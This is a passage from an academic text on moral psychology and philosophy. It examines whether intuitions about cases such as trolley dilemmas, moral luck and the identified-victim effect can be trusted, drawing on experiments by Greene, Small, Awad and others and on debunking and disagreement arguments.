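However, people can also reject the Repugnant Conclusion on the basis of a principle. Parfit imagined the enormous population having only muzak and potatoes, and suggested that perhaps no number of such lives could make up for the loss of the best things in life. Someone who believes this does not need to picture two trillion people, any more than she needs to picture every even number to believe that none of them is odd. She could be wrong, but not because she failed to imagine so many people.

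A simpler check is to use smaller numbers. Ten people with 100 units of welfare each have slightly less in total than 1,001 people with one unit each, and 1,001 people would fit in a school. If the group of ten still seems much better, the size of the numbers is probably not the main source of the intuition. Someone with this intuition may still be failing to add up small benefits, but that is a different explanation and needs its own evidence.

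Some evidence suggests that intuitions about populations go wrong for other reasons. In nine experiments with 5,776 participants, Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2022) found that people cared about both total and average welfare. Their concern for the average even led them to judge that adding suffering people to a miserable world would improve it, as long as the new people suffered less than the others. That judgment is very hard to defend. Participants gave more weight to the total when prompted to reflect. This gives Huemer some support, but preferring a larger total in such cases is a much weaker position than accepting the Repugnant Conclusion.

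### A girl in Mali

Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) paid people five dollars for filling in a questionnaire and then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who was desperately poor and faced severe hunger. Others read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of people in Africa. Those who read about Rokia gave $2.38 on average, while those who read the statistics gave $1.14. A third group, who read both, gave $1.43.

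The experiment became the standard demonstration of the identified-victim effect, the tendency to help a particular person more readily than a larger number of unknown people. The effect is also the least secure finding in this section. A meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley in 2016 combined 41 results and found an average correlation of only 0.05. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2023) reanalysed those results and found signs of publication bias. They then repeated two of the original experiments with about 1,000 participants and found no identified-victim effect.

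The replication does not show that the original result was a fluke, because it used hypothetical donations, while the original participants gave up real money. Maier and colleagues suggest that scope neglect may be a better description of the pattern, since their participants gave about as much to one child as to millions.

If the effect is real, there is a good case that it misleads people. The children in the statistics also have names, and they are no less hungry because the donor doesn't know those names. Someone who would give more to Rokia should at least be able to name a difference between her and them that justifies it.

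Some philosophers think that identified people can have stronger claims. Suppose a rescue team can spend its budget either on saving a trapped miner, who will certainly die without help, or on a safety measure that would remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of death from each of a thousand other miners. Each option saves one life on average. One version of contractualism tests an act by whether anyone affected could reasonably object to it. On this view, the trapped miner has the strongest complaint, since he faces certain death while each of the others faces only a small risk.

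Critics reply that somebody will probably die if the team neglects safety, and that his death will be just as bad. But even if the contractualist is right about the miners, this does not justify favouring Rokia. The hungry people in the statistics are already in danger, as she is, rather than each facing a tiny risk of hunger. The donor just doesn't know who they are.

### Two drivers

Two drivers neglect to have their brakes checked, and both drive down the same street at the same speed. A child runs in front of one of them, and he can't stop in time. The other gets home safely. Thomas Nagel used an example like this in 1979 to present the problem of moral luck. People tend to put more blame on the driver who hit the child, yet they also tend to believe that nobody is to blame for things outside their control, and neither driver controlled whether a child would run into the road.

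Psychologists have found that outcomes affect people's judgments of a decision even when they know everything the agent knew. In a 1988 study of medical decisions and gambles by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, participants rated the same decision as better when it happened to turn out well. Sriraj Aiyer and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with 692 people in 2023 and found an effect of 0.77 standard deviations. The effect appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not influence their ratings.

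Outcomes affect moral judgments much less when people see the cases together. Spranca and colleagues also varied whether the harm in their stories came about, and placed the endings side by side. Only 9 of their 57 students judged the same behaviour more harshly in at least one story because it caused harm. Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery (2019) studied judgments of lucky and unlucky agents. When different people read about each agent, the outcome affected judgments of blame, wrongness, permissibility and punishment. The vast majority of people who compared the two agents judged them equally blameworthy, although judgments of punishment remained more sensitive to the outcome.

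Kneer and Machery also found that the separate judgments differed because people who read about the bad outcome thought it had been more likely, and therefore that the agent had been more negligent. In ordinary life, this is often a good inference. Suppose that one driver in ten neglects his brakes, and that neglect makes an accident ten times as likely. An accident then raises the probability that the driver neglected his brakes from 10% to about 53%. In Nagel's example, however, the drivers are stipulated to be equally careless, so the accident provides no further evidence about either of them.

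This is good evidence that much of the difference in blame comes from a mistake about the facts of the case rather than from a false moral principle. Nagel's problem is harder to dismiss. He pointed out that people do not fully control their characters or the situations they face either, so someone who excludes everything due to luck may have nobody left to blame. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own, and observed that we would think badly of him if he felt only what a bystander feels. The unlucky driver may also owe the child's family an apology and compensation, which the other driver does not owe to anyone. It is therefore possible to hold that the drivers differ in what they owe without claiming that one is a worse person.

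### Seeing both cases

When people compare the cases directly, most stop blaming the unlucky driver more than the lucky one, but in the tennis story most of the students still thought that John's recommendation was worse than his silence. Direct comparison makes people somewhat more sensitive to numbers. Kahneman and Shane Frederick argued in 2002 that people who value several quantities in turn respond to the number, but that a larger number usually adds a modest amount to the value instead of multiplying it. Philosophers who have compared Parfit's two populations for decades still find his conclusion repugnant.

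Rokia's case shows why we shouldn't assume that every change of this kind is an improvement. In another of their experiments, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic told some people about the identified-victim effect before asking for a donation. The average gift to Rokia fell from $2.83 to $1.36, while the average gift in response to the statistics rose only from $1.17 to $1.26. People became more consistent almost entirely by giving less to Rokia. If the original difference was a mistake, it is much more plausible that people were giving too little to the many than too much to her.

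Comparing cases side by side introduces a bias of its own. A reader given two stories that differ in only one feature is prompted to ask whether that feature should matter, and if she can't immediately think of a reason why it should, she may feel that she ought to give the same answer to both. In an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), published as *Can We Trust Our Intuitions?*, Kahneman raised a different concern. People meet moral problems one at a time, so a rule that seems compelling to a philosopher comparing two cases may make no sense to someone living through one of them. He still thought that comparison gives people a better chance of being consistent.

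One of his examples is an experiment by Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland, in which people decided how much compensation to award a man who was shot during a robbery. The median award was $100,000 higher if the robbery happened in a shop he had never visited than if it happened in his usual one. The participants had responded to how easily he might have avoided the robbery, but people who see both versions readily agree that the choice of shop is irrelevant to how much he should get.

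Kahneman contrasted this with Footbridge. He could find no sensible rule that explains why pushing the man is wrong, and he doubted that anyone could devise one. He still found the act deeply repugnant, and comparing it with Switch did not change his reaction. Someone who shares that reaction may have noticed something she cannot put into words. She may instead have an illusion that comparison cannot remove, as with the Müller-Lyer lines, which look unequal even side by side.

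The reason a person changes her mind matters. If she blamed the unlucky driver more because she assumed he had been more careless, and then learns that he was not, she has corrected an error. But if she decides that John's silence was as bad as his recommendation only because she can't say what the difference is, she may have given up a true belief.

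## Whether the origin of an intuition can discredit it

A woman might think John's recommendation was worse than his silence but be unable to say why. She could also ask what made her think so. If the cause has nothing to do with right and wrong, she seems to have a reason to trust the thought less. A debunking argument is the general form of this reasoning, in which a belief loses support because its causes have no suitable connection with the truth.

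The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrates the idea with an imaginary pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Suppose you discover that you believe this only because someone slipped you the pill. Your belief is true, but you should stop being confident of it until you have looked it up, because the pill would have given you the same belief whoever had won.

In 2011, Guy Kahane set out the general form, which is roughly this:

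1. A person believes a claim because of a certain process.
2. That process does not track the truth of such claims.
3. Therefore, her belief is unjustified.

A debunking argument offers an undercutting defeater, which challenges the intuition's support for the claim without showing that the claim is false. Pointing out that a claim with disreputable origins can be true is therefore no objection, and other evidence could still support the claim. In terms of probability, the second premise implies a likelihood ratio of 1, so the intuition is no evidence for the claim. If the process only partly explains the intuition, the argument reduces the intuition's support without removing it.

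Some arguments for discrediting moral intuitions by their origin are selective, meaning they apply to certain intuitions but not others. They require evidence that the other intuitions have better causes. Global arguments apply to all moral beliefs, usually by appeal to evolution, and fail if they also discredit the science they rely on.

### Trolleys in the scanner

The best-known selective argument began with a brain-imaging study that Joshua Greene and colleagues published in 2001. Berker (2009) describes the study in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*. In each of two experiments, nine people lay in a scanner and judged more than fifty dilemmas. Greene's team classed a moral dilemma as "personal" if the act would probably cause serious bodily harm to particular people, other than by deflecting an existing threat onto them. Pushing the man in Footbridge is therefore personal,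 while turning the trolley is impersonal. The researchers used the version of the trolley case in which you are the driver.

Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, and impersonal ones produced more in areas associated with reasoning and working memory. Greene proposed that two processes compete. In his view, automatic emotional reactions drive characteristically deontological judgments, such as that it is wrong to push the man even to save five. (Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences.) Slower, controlled reasoning drives characteristically consequentialist judgments, such as that the driver may turn the trolley.

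If this is right, people who approve of pushing the man have to override an emotional reaction, which should take time. Greene's team reported that people took 6.8 seconds on average to approve of a personal act and 5.0 seconds to reject one. But the average time for rejections was lowered by some cases that nearly everyone rejected quickly. In one, an architect considers pushing his unpleasant boss off a building. In another, a man considers hiring someone to rape his wife so that she will appreciate him when he comforts her. Without such cases, there was no reliable difference. In *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, Greene (2010) accepts that the 2001 response times do not support his theory, but he rejects Berker's description of the analysis as statistically invalid.

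In 2008, Greene and colleagues ran a better test of the same idea by giving people a second, mentally demanding task while they judged difficult personal dilemmas. The task slowed consequentialist answers but not deontological ones, as the theory predicts. However, it did not make consequentialist answers less common, which is surprising if they depend on reasoning that the task disrupts. Time pressure has had a clearer effect. *Efficient Kill*, a study by Trémolière and Bonnefon cited in *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*, found that people who had to answer quickly gave fewer consequentialist answers when the sacrifice would save relatively few lives, but not when it would save the most.

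Greene also relies on studies of patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion. Three laboratories found that these patients were more willing than other people to accept harming someone directly for a greater benefit.

### Evidence against a simple split

In 2019, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people to answer each moral dilemma twice, first quickly while doing a memory task, and again after they had time to think. Most people whose final answer was consequentialist had given the same answer the first time. So some consequentialist judgments seem to be intuitive too, rather than the result of slow reasoning correcting a deontological reaction.

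Kahane and colleagues had raised a related problem in 2012. In the standard dilemmas, the consequentialist answer is usually the counterintuitive one, so brain scans cannot show which feature explains a difference in brain activity. Kahane's team added cases in which the deontological answer is counterintuitive, such as refusing to tell a harmless lie that would spare someone pain. Most of the differences in brain activity depended on whether an answer was intuitive, not on whether it was consequentialist. In 2015, they reported that people who readily accept sacrifices in trolley cases do not generally show more impartial concern for others, for example by favouring donations to distant strangers.

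Another difficulty, which Dale and Gawronski (2022) point out in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, is that the consequentialist option in an ordinary trolley experiment is to act and the deontological option is to do nothing. Someone who would pull the lever whether it saved five people or only one favours acting regardless of the number of lives saved. Dale and Gawronski therefore prefer the CNI model, which varies whether the act does more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbids or requires it.

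The model measures sensitivity to consequences by how much more often people act when acting does more good than harm than when it doesn't. Suppose a distracting task lowers approval of a forbidden act from 60 to 50 per cent when its benefits are large, and from 30 to 20 per cent when they are small. The gap is 30 points with or without the task, so people care about consequences as much as before. The lower approval could mean that they are following norms more closely or that they are more reluctant to act. To find out which, researchers look at cases in which a norm requires action. If the task makes people act less often there too, it has made them more reluctant to act rather than more obedient to norms. Gawronski and colleagues reported in 2017 that distraction had this effect.

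There is decent evidence that an automatic emotional reaction contributes to many people's judgment about Footbridge. There is much less evidence that deontological judgments in general come from emotion and consequentialist ones from reasoning. When Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify the dilemmas from the 2001 study, a majority thought only 5 of 19 personal dilemmas involved a choice between a deontological and a consequentialist option.

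### The premise about relevance

Peter Singer argued in 2005 that Greene's results discredit the intuition about Footbridge. For most of human history, people could seriously hurt one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so humans developed a strong emotional aversion to such violence. They had no opportunity to develop a similar aversion to switches. Singer thought it makes no moral difference whether someone is killed by a method that was possible a million years ago or by one that became possible two centuries ago. He and Greene concluded that people should distrust their deontological intuitions but not their consequentialist judgments.

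Berker thinks that some tempting versions of this inference are plainly bad. An emotional origin does not show that an intuition is unreliable, because emotions may help people notice what matters. Calling the reaction a rough shortcut assumes that we already know the right answers it is missing. An evolutionary origin doesn't separate the two kinds of judgment either, since the capacity for consequentialist thinking also evolved. The best version, in his view, goes like this:

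1. The emotional processing behind deontological intuitions responds to whether a harm is personal.
2. Whether a harm is personal is morally irrelevant.
3. So deontological intuitions respond to a morally irrelevant factor.
4. So deontological intuitions, unlike consequentialist ones, carry no genuine weight.

Berker's main objection is that the argument does not depend on the neuroscience. It is just as good without the word "emotional", and it would not matter if a single brain process produced both kinds of judgment. The argument rests mostly on its second premise, which is a moral judgment that brain scans cannot establish. He also doubts that the step to the final conclusion is fair. A deontologist could reply that consequentialist thinking leaves out something relevant, such as the fact that each person has only her own life to live.

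The first premise has problems too. In one of Kamm's cases, five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. You can swing them to safety, but the turntable will crush a bystander. Turning it counts as personal by the 2001 definition, but Kamm thinks it is permissible. Greene has accepted that the definition was wrong.

Greene replies that an argument can need a moral premise and still depend on science. Suppose researchers find that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in death-penalty cases. To conclude that some of these decisions are unfair, we must also assume that race ought to be irrelevant, which no experiment can show. But the conclusion still depends on the research, since without it nobody would know that the juries were going wrong.

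He applies this to a study from 2009, in which separate groups judged four versions of Footbridge:

| How the bystander gets the man onto the track | Found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | 31% |
| Pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch next to him | 59% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch somewhere else | 63% |

Muscular force made a large difference to participants' judgments, while touch and distance made little. The effect remained after Greene's team adjusted for some participants' doubts that the man's body would stop the trolley. Hardly anyone believes that it is morally worse to kill a man by pushing him than by dropping him through a trapdoor, so Greene's opponents share his moral premise.

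This is a good reply to the claim that science contributes nothing. Greene and Berker disagree less about neuroscience than they seem to. Greene agrees that brain scans matter only because they support a psychological theory, which other evidence could also support, and Berker allows that scans may suggest where to look for the features people respond to.

The argument still has limited force against the intuition that pushing is wrong. In the first version, 69 per cent of people objected to pushing, and in the last, 37 per cent still objected to using the distant switch. If nobody is more tolerant of pushing than of the switch, a little under half of those who objected to pushing would have accepted the switch, and the rest would have objected to both. The same study found that force mattered only when the bystander used the victim's death as a means of saving the five. Deontologists have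 long thought that using someone in this way is wrong, so people may be reacting partly to something deontologists can defend.

Dale and Gawronski also point out that the experiment does not show which judgments are mistaken. People may be too hard on the bystander who pushes, or too easy on the one who pulls a switch. Greene answers that consequentialist reasoning cannot be responsible for the difference, because it depends only on the number of deaths, which is the same in all four versions. That seems right, but it is also true of any principle that ignores force, including a strict rule against killing one person to save others, which would forbid the act in all four versions.

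### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Greene has a broader argument that does not depend on pushing. He compares the moral mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Automatic settings work well for the situations their designers had in mind. Moral intuitions should likewise work well for problems that people have had a chance to learn about by trial and error, in their own lives, in their culture or in the course of evolution. It would be a kind of miracle if they also worked well for fundamentally new problems, such as climate change, so people should reason about those problems instead. Greene thinks that intuition produces deontological judgments and reasoning produces consequentialist ones, so *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (Greene, 2014) concludes that moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism.

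The advice to distrust quick reactions to new problems is sensible, but it is hard to say which problems are new. Nobody has faced a runaway trolley that only a large man could stop, yet people have plenty of experience with pushing and killing. If the evidence against a simple split between intuitive deontology and deliberate consequentialism is right, careful reasoning also need not be consequentialist. For example, a deontologist can reason carefully about how climate change affects the rights of people who did not cause it.

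Reasoning also needs a starting point, and Harel argues in *On the Irrelevance of Neuroscience to Moral Theory* that consequentialist theories depend on intuitions too. Everyone agrees that saving more lives is better when nothing else is at stake. But consequentialists also believe that nothing except consequences ever matters, and they cannot establish that by counting how many people die.

Greene's argument works better on another of his examples, which Singer also uses. People feel obliged to save a child drowning in a nearby pond but not a child thousands of miles away. Our ancestors could not help distant strangers, so humans would probably lack a strong reaction to distant need whether or not they had a duty to respond to it. If so, the lack of a reaction is poor evidence that there is no duty. But this does not show that there is one. To show that, Singer relies on the intuition about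 the pond, which evolution presumably helped to produce.

### Street's dilemma

If evolution discredits the indifference to distant children, it may discredit the concern for near ones too. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that it threatens everything a realist believes about value. Her argument, in outline:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on which things people judge to be good or bad. For example, parents everywhere tend to think they have special reason to look after their own children.
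2. A realist must say either that this influence has no connection with the independent truth about value, or that it has one.
3. If there is no connection, selection has pushed people's judgments in directions that have nothing to do with the truth, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the judgments were mostly right.
4. If there is a connection, the obvious explanation is that seeing the truth about value helped our ancestors to survive. But this is bad science. Parents who thought they should feed their children did feed them, and more of those children survived. This explains why people think so without supposing that it is true.
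5. So the realist must accept either that her judgments about value are probably unreliable or a poor scientific explanation.

According to Street, careful thinking would not free people's value judgments from the influence of evolution, because they would have to test some of these judgments against others that selection has also influenced.

The argument is not supposed to discredit science, because true beliefs about the physical world are useful. A man who cannot tell whether a tiger is nearby will have fewer descendants, partly because he is wrong about the tiger. By contrast, the explanation of why parents care for their children seems to work equally well whether or not they have a moral reason to do so.

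David Enoch, a moral realist, replied in 2010 that a third factor could connect evolution with moral truth. Low air pressure, for example, explains both a falling barometer and the storm that follows, although neither causes the other. Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection led people to value things that promote survival, so if he is right, many of those things are good. People's moral judgments would then often be true, even though the truth didn't cause them. Enoch doesn't need evolution to have made people right about everything, since they could use their true judgments to correct false ones.

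The obvious objection is that Enoch's reply starts from a belief about value, when the issue is whether any such beliefs are reliable. Enoch's defenders answer, as Cummins's critics do, that nobody could defend the reliability of eyesight without making a similar assumption, so it would be unfair to forbid realists from using any moral beliefs at all.

This defence is only partly convincing. Charles Darwin imagined that if humans had lived under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A philosopher among them could take it as obvious that the good of the hive comes first, observe that selection had led her people to value it, and conclude that their moral beliefs were reliable. Her explanation would have the same form as Enoch's. His reply shows that a realist who already has justified moral beliefs can explain how they came to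 be true. But if someone does not know whether she is in the same position as the women in the hive, his reply gives her no reason to trust her moral beliefs.

Anti-realists can accept nearly all of this. Street herself argues that truths about value depend on what people value, which explains why the two agree. On her view, evolution shaped what people care about, and what they care about determines what is good for them to pursue. The drawback is that the women in the hive might not be mistaken, at least by their own standards. Anti-realists can still make selective debunking arguments. If a woman finds that her contempt for a neighbour comes from envy, and she does not think envy is a good guide to what people deserve, her own standards give her a reason to discount that contempt.

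### Whether utilitarianism escapes

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued in 2012 that at least one moral belief survives the evolutionary argument. Selection favours people who care most about themselves, their relatives and those who return favours. It would not favour the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own, which Sidgwick took to be self-evident. They suggested that people discovered this principle by reason, much as they discovered advanced mathematics, using an ability that evolved for other purposes. By contrast, evolution would be expected to produce beliefs in favour of partiality whether or not they were true. If they are right, an argument meant to undermine all of morality instead supports utilitarianism.

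In 2014, Kahane questioned whether the principle is enough to support utilitarianism. It requires counting everyone's good equally, but does not specify what is good. Utilitarians usually add that pleasure or well-being is good and that suffering is bad. Evolution easily explains why people think pain is bad, since animals that did not mind being injured would soon die. If evolutionary explanations discredit the belief that parents should favour their children, it is unclear why they don't also discredit the belief that pain is bad. Without that belief, a utilitarian would not know what is good for anyone.

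A utilitarian could say that people know pain is bad by feeling it. That may well be right, but it amounts to saying that a belief can be justified even though evolution can explain it, and a parent could say the same about her love for her child.

The origin of impartiality is also less clear than the argument requires. People who cooperate need rules that their partners will accept, and a habit of treating like cases alike may have helped them. Cultures could then have extended the habit to strangers. So even if selection did not directly produce the belief in impartiality, it does not follow that reason did.

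### Julie and Mark again

Some critics try to discredit intuitions by arguing that people's reasons have little to do with their judgments. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues based this claim partly on interviews with 30 students around 2000 about a story in which a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, sleep together once. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* recounts, people said that the couple might have a child with birth defects, although the story says they took precautions. When the interviewer reminded them of this, they kept their judgment and said things like "I don't know why it's wrong, it just is." Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. He concluded that people usually make moral judgments almost instantly and make up the reasons afterwards.

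In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), Edward Royzman and colleagues argued that the participants had reasons that the interviewers did not credit. Many did not believe that the affair would do no harm. This doubt is reasonable, since a real brother and sister could not know in advance how they would feel afterwards. Others thought that incest was wrong in itself, which is a reason even if an interviewer finds it unsatisfying. Once the researchers set these people aside, almost nobody was dumbfounded.

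Cillian McHugh and colleagues have since defended a weaker version of Haidt's finding. In a 2020 study, they counted a reason only if people endorsed it from a list, mentioned it themselves and applied it consistently to other cases. Many who endorsed the idea that the act might cause harm did not meet the other two conditions, and some participants were still dumbfounded. In 2023, the team also found dumbfounded answers in samples from China, India and the Middle East.

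So dumbfounding probably happens, but less often than Haidt's interviews suggested. It is also weak evidence about whether a judgment is true. Greene mentions that children can tell men's faces from women's without knowing which features they use. Someone who cannot explain a moral judgment might likewise be responding to something real. A person who invents her reasons after judging cannot cite them as the basis for her judgment, but her intuition may still be evidence.

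To discredit an intuition by its origin, a critic has to explain where it came from. Greene argues that the aversion to incest evolved because children of close relatives are more likely to inherit genetic diseases. He imagines a half-brother and half-sister who met as adults, fell in love and have both been sterilised. They have almost no chance of having a sick child, but their relationship will still disgust many people. The danger that explains the disgust is absent, so the disgust is not good evidence that they are doing wrong.

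Greene concludes only that if the relationship does no harm, and nobody can justify condemning it without relying on intuition, there is no reason to believe it is wrong. This seems a good argument about that couple. It would not rebut someone who thinks that sexual relationships between siblings tend to damage families, because the evolutionary explanation does not undermine that reason.

### How far debunking can go

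All the selective arguments depend on a judgment that some factor is morally irrelevant. In *Debunking debunking* (2016), Regina Rini pointed out that this judgment also comes from a psychological process, whose trustworthiness can be questioned. To defend it, the debunker must make another moral judgment, which is open to the same question. She will never justify her original conclusion if this continues forever, and if she stops, she has to explain why her last judgment deserves trust when the one she attacked did not. Berker had made a similar point by asking whether researchers should next scan people while they judge which factors are relevant, and then again while they judge the relevance of the factors behind those judgments.

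Rini's regress is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that no moral judgment deserves trust until psychologists have approved its causes. Like the demand to calibrate every source, that requirement would leave nothing we could rely on to assess the rest. But a debunker can stop the regress at a judgment that both sides accept and have no particular reason to doubt, such as that a defendant's race should not affect his sentence. People can be justified in believing this without scientific evidence about what causes the belief.

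In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), Joshua May raises a different problem for debunkers. To discredit a large class of moral beliefs, they must identify an influence on those beliefs that is both substantial and irrelevant to their truth. May argues that such influences are hard to find. The wording of a question, for example, is irrelevant but usually has a modest effect. People's judgments depend heavily on whether someone intended a harm, but most people think intention is morally relevant.

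Muscular force seems to be an exception, since it is morally irrelevant yet changed the verdicts of more than a quarter of Greene's participants. The exception is narrow, which fits May's claim that debunkers can discredit particular beliefs more easily than whole areas of morality. The arguments about force, the sterilised couple and distant strangers all succeed to some degree because they identify a specific cause and rely on a moral premise that people on both sides can accept. Greene's and Singer's general case against deontology lacks such a premise. Street's argument means that realists need an explanation, which they have so far given only by relying on some of their moral beliefs.

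A reader can test whether muscular force explains her reaction to Transplant by changing the case. Suppose the surgeon presses a button in another building, and a machine removes the young man's organs. If that seems just as wrong to her, Greene's experiment gives her no reason to distrust the intuition.

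## Disagreement between people and the intuitions of experts

Someone who finds nothing wrong with the causes of her intuition may still discover that other people don't share it. If they understand the case as well as she does, she has to ask why she should trust her intuition over theirs. How serious this problem is depends partly on how much people's intuitions differ.

### Trolleys in 42 countries

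*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) is the largest comparison of trolley judgments and uses answers from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. Participants judged Switch, Footbridge and Loop, in which the trolley turns onto a track where one worker's body will stop it. For each case, they saw pictures of the two outcomes and chose what the man in the scenario should do. In the average country, 81 per cent sacrificed the one person in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. In all 42 countries, the sacrifice was most popular in Switch and least popular in Footbridge.

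The percentages varied a good deal between countries, most of all for Footbridge. Earlier researchers often compared the United States with China or Japan. Awad and colleagues found that this exaggerates the difference between West and East, because Americans were among the Western participants most willing to sacrifice someone, while Chinese and Japanese participants were among the least willing in Asia.

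The participants had chosen to visit a website about moral dilemmas, and about a third of them were young men with a college education. Such people may agree with each other more than with their neighbours, so finding the same order in many countries is less impressive than it seems. The sample may also explain why half of the participants would push the man, when only 31 per cent accepted this in Greene's experiment. Awad and colleagues mention another possible reason, that acceptance has risen over the decades and is now around 45 to 60 per cent among people born after 1990.

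Concern for reputation may explain some of the variation between countries. Other research, mostly in the West, suggests that people distrust anyone who would sacrifice one person to save several. This distrust does more harm in a society where people have few chances to replace the friends they lose. In the 23 countries with data on how easily people form new relationships, people accepted the sacrifice more often where this was easier, with a correlation of 0.67 for Switch and 0.64 for Footbridge. These correlations do not show that reputation is the cause. If it is, some people may privately approve of pushing the man in Footbridge but not say so, while others may never seriously consider it. In both cases, their answers would be weaker evidence that pushing him is wrong.

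*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated Greene's experiment on muscular force in 45 countries. People in Western, Eastern and Southern countries were more reluctant to sacrifice someone to save others when doing so required force. Greene also found that force matters only when the victim's death is a means of saving the others. This result was replicated in the West, but the evidence from the other two regions was inconclusive.

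The effect of force illustrates why agreement between cultures does not show that an intuition is correct. If force is morally irrelevant, as both Greene and his opponents believe, people all over the world make the same mistake, perhaps because they have the same kind of mind.

Other distinctions are less widely shared. In 2010, Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser reported that people in a rural Mayan community shared Western participants' view that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, but did not think harmful acts worse than harmful omissions. Each experiment had only about 30 participants, so the evidence is limited, but it counts against the view that every competent adult would see a difference between recommending the salad dressing to the tennis player and keeping quiet. Awad and colleagues also cite research in which the distinction between deliberate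 and accidental wrongs mattered less in some cultures than in others, and not at all in some small-scale societies.

### Two lists of studies

Knobe (2019), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences*, argued that groups of people differ much less in their philosophical intuitions than one would expect. He cited 30 studies with a total of 12,696 participants. Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accused him of cherry-picking. They listed 100 studies that report differences associated with culture, gender, age, social class, personality and other characteristics. Even without the three largest, these studies had more than 93,000 participants.

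Neither list shows how much moral intuitions vary. Stich and Machery included only studies that found a difference and did not list the size of the differences, some of which they acknowledge are rather small. In a study of 10,000 people, a gap of three percentage points can be statistically significant. Many of the studies are about knowledge, free will or the meaning of names rather than morality. Stich and Machery think that researchers know very little about the extent of the differences and next to nothing about how stable they are.

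In his reply, *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe accepts that groups differ but claims that when researchers find an odd pattern in one group, they usually find it in others too. For example, Kevin Tobia asked people about a man whose personality changes after a brain injury. They were more likely to say that he was still the same person if he had become morally better than if he had become worse. When Vilius Dranseika and colleagues repeated the experiment in six cultures, they found a clear effect in the same direction in five of them.

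The trolley results support both sides, since the three cases rank in the same order everywhere but the level of acceptance varies. The shared order helps a philosopher who wants to show that Switch and Footbridge differ in some morally relevant way. It is not enough for one who wants to refute consequentialism with the premise that pushing the man is wrong, because people could rank pushing below turning the trolley and still think that both are right.

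### What people disagree about

People can disagree about a moral question without having different moral intuitions. In one of Bedke's examples, two people disagree about boiling lobsters alive only because one thinks lobsters feel pain. They could settle it by learning whether lobsters do. Two people may also share the intuition about the surgeon and still disagree because one is a consequentialist.

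Others agree about which considerations matter but weigh them differently. People who disagree about Footbridge can all accept that saving five people counts in favour of pushing the man and that his death counts against it. This is still a moral disagreement, but it is compatible with W. D. Ross's view, because he thought that such considerations were self-evident but did not think that their relative weights were.

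Critics of self-evidence object that people disagree about the principles too. If understanding a principle were enough to know it is true, everyone who understood it should accept it. In 1706, Samuel Clarke, an early intuitionist, blamed the exceptions on stupidity, corruption or perverseness. Richard Price allowed that an intuition can be faint and obscure, and Ross thought some truths become evident only once people reach a certain moral maturity. These replies explain how a self-evident truth could fail to persuade everyone, but they are much less convincing about moral philosophers, who have often spent decades thinking about the same few principles and still disagree.

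### A box of thermometers

When people do have conflicting intuitions, a sceptic can argue as follows:

1. On some moral questions, people have conflicting intuitions, and at least one side is mistaken.
2. A person on one side often has no independent reason to think that her intuitions are more reliable than those of the people on the other side.
3. In that situation, her intuition does not justify her in believing that her side is right.

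An anti-realist who thinks moral truth depends on each person's own attitudes can reject the first premise, since both sides might be right by their own standards. Realists need a different reply to the argument.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong compares someone who relies on a disputed intuition to someone who picks a thermometer at random from a box of a hundred, knowing that some of them are unreliable. She can read the temperature it shows, but she can't tell whether the thermometer is reliable.

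How worried she should be depends on how many of the thermometers are bad. If only five in a hundred are, she can be 95 per cent confident that hers is fine. But if half show one temperature and half show another, at least half must be wrong. The same is true of people who split evenly over Footbridge. If there is one right answer, half of them have missed it, whichever it is, and as a group they have done no better than chance.

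In *Moral Intuitions, Moral Perceptions, and Moral Dilemmas*, Killoren (2012) uses a coin toss as the minimum standard for intuition. He imagines two people who want to do the right thing. Jeb considers the facts and asks himself whether the act seems right, while Matt tosses a coin. Killoren argues that neither psychology nor disagreement gives us good reason to think that Jeb's method is no better than Matt's. He adds that a method can be worth using without justifying belief. If a coin lands heads 50.1 per cent of the time, a gambler should bet on heads, but he isn't justified in believing that the next toss will be heads.

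The sceptic's argument is strongest against the intuitions that divide people most evenly, such as those about Footbridge. But an even split there doesn't show that intuition is no better than a coin toss on every moral question. In Switch, four in five people chose to turn the trolley, and nearly everyone thinks that the surgeon may not operate. On questions like these, either most people are right or most people are wrong, and disagreement alone doesn't show which.

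Bedke thinks that the comparison with thermometers overstates the problem, even for disputed intuitions. It can be reasonable to believe one's own eyes when other people report that things look different to them. If a woman is looking straight at a tree and a stranger insists that it is not there, she has more reason to doubt the stranger than to doubt that the tree is there.

Disagreement sometimes undermines the evidence that appearances give us. In 2015, people all over the world saw the same photograph of a dress, some as blue and black and others as white and gold. Once a viewer knew that people with normal eyesight saw it differently, the way it looked to her was no longer a good reason to believe anything about the dress's colour.

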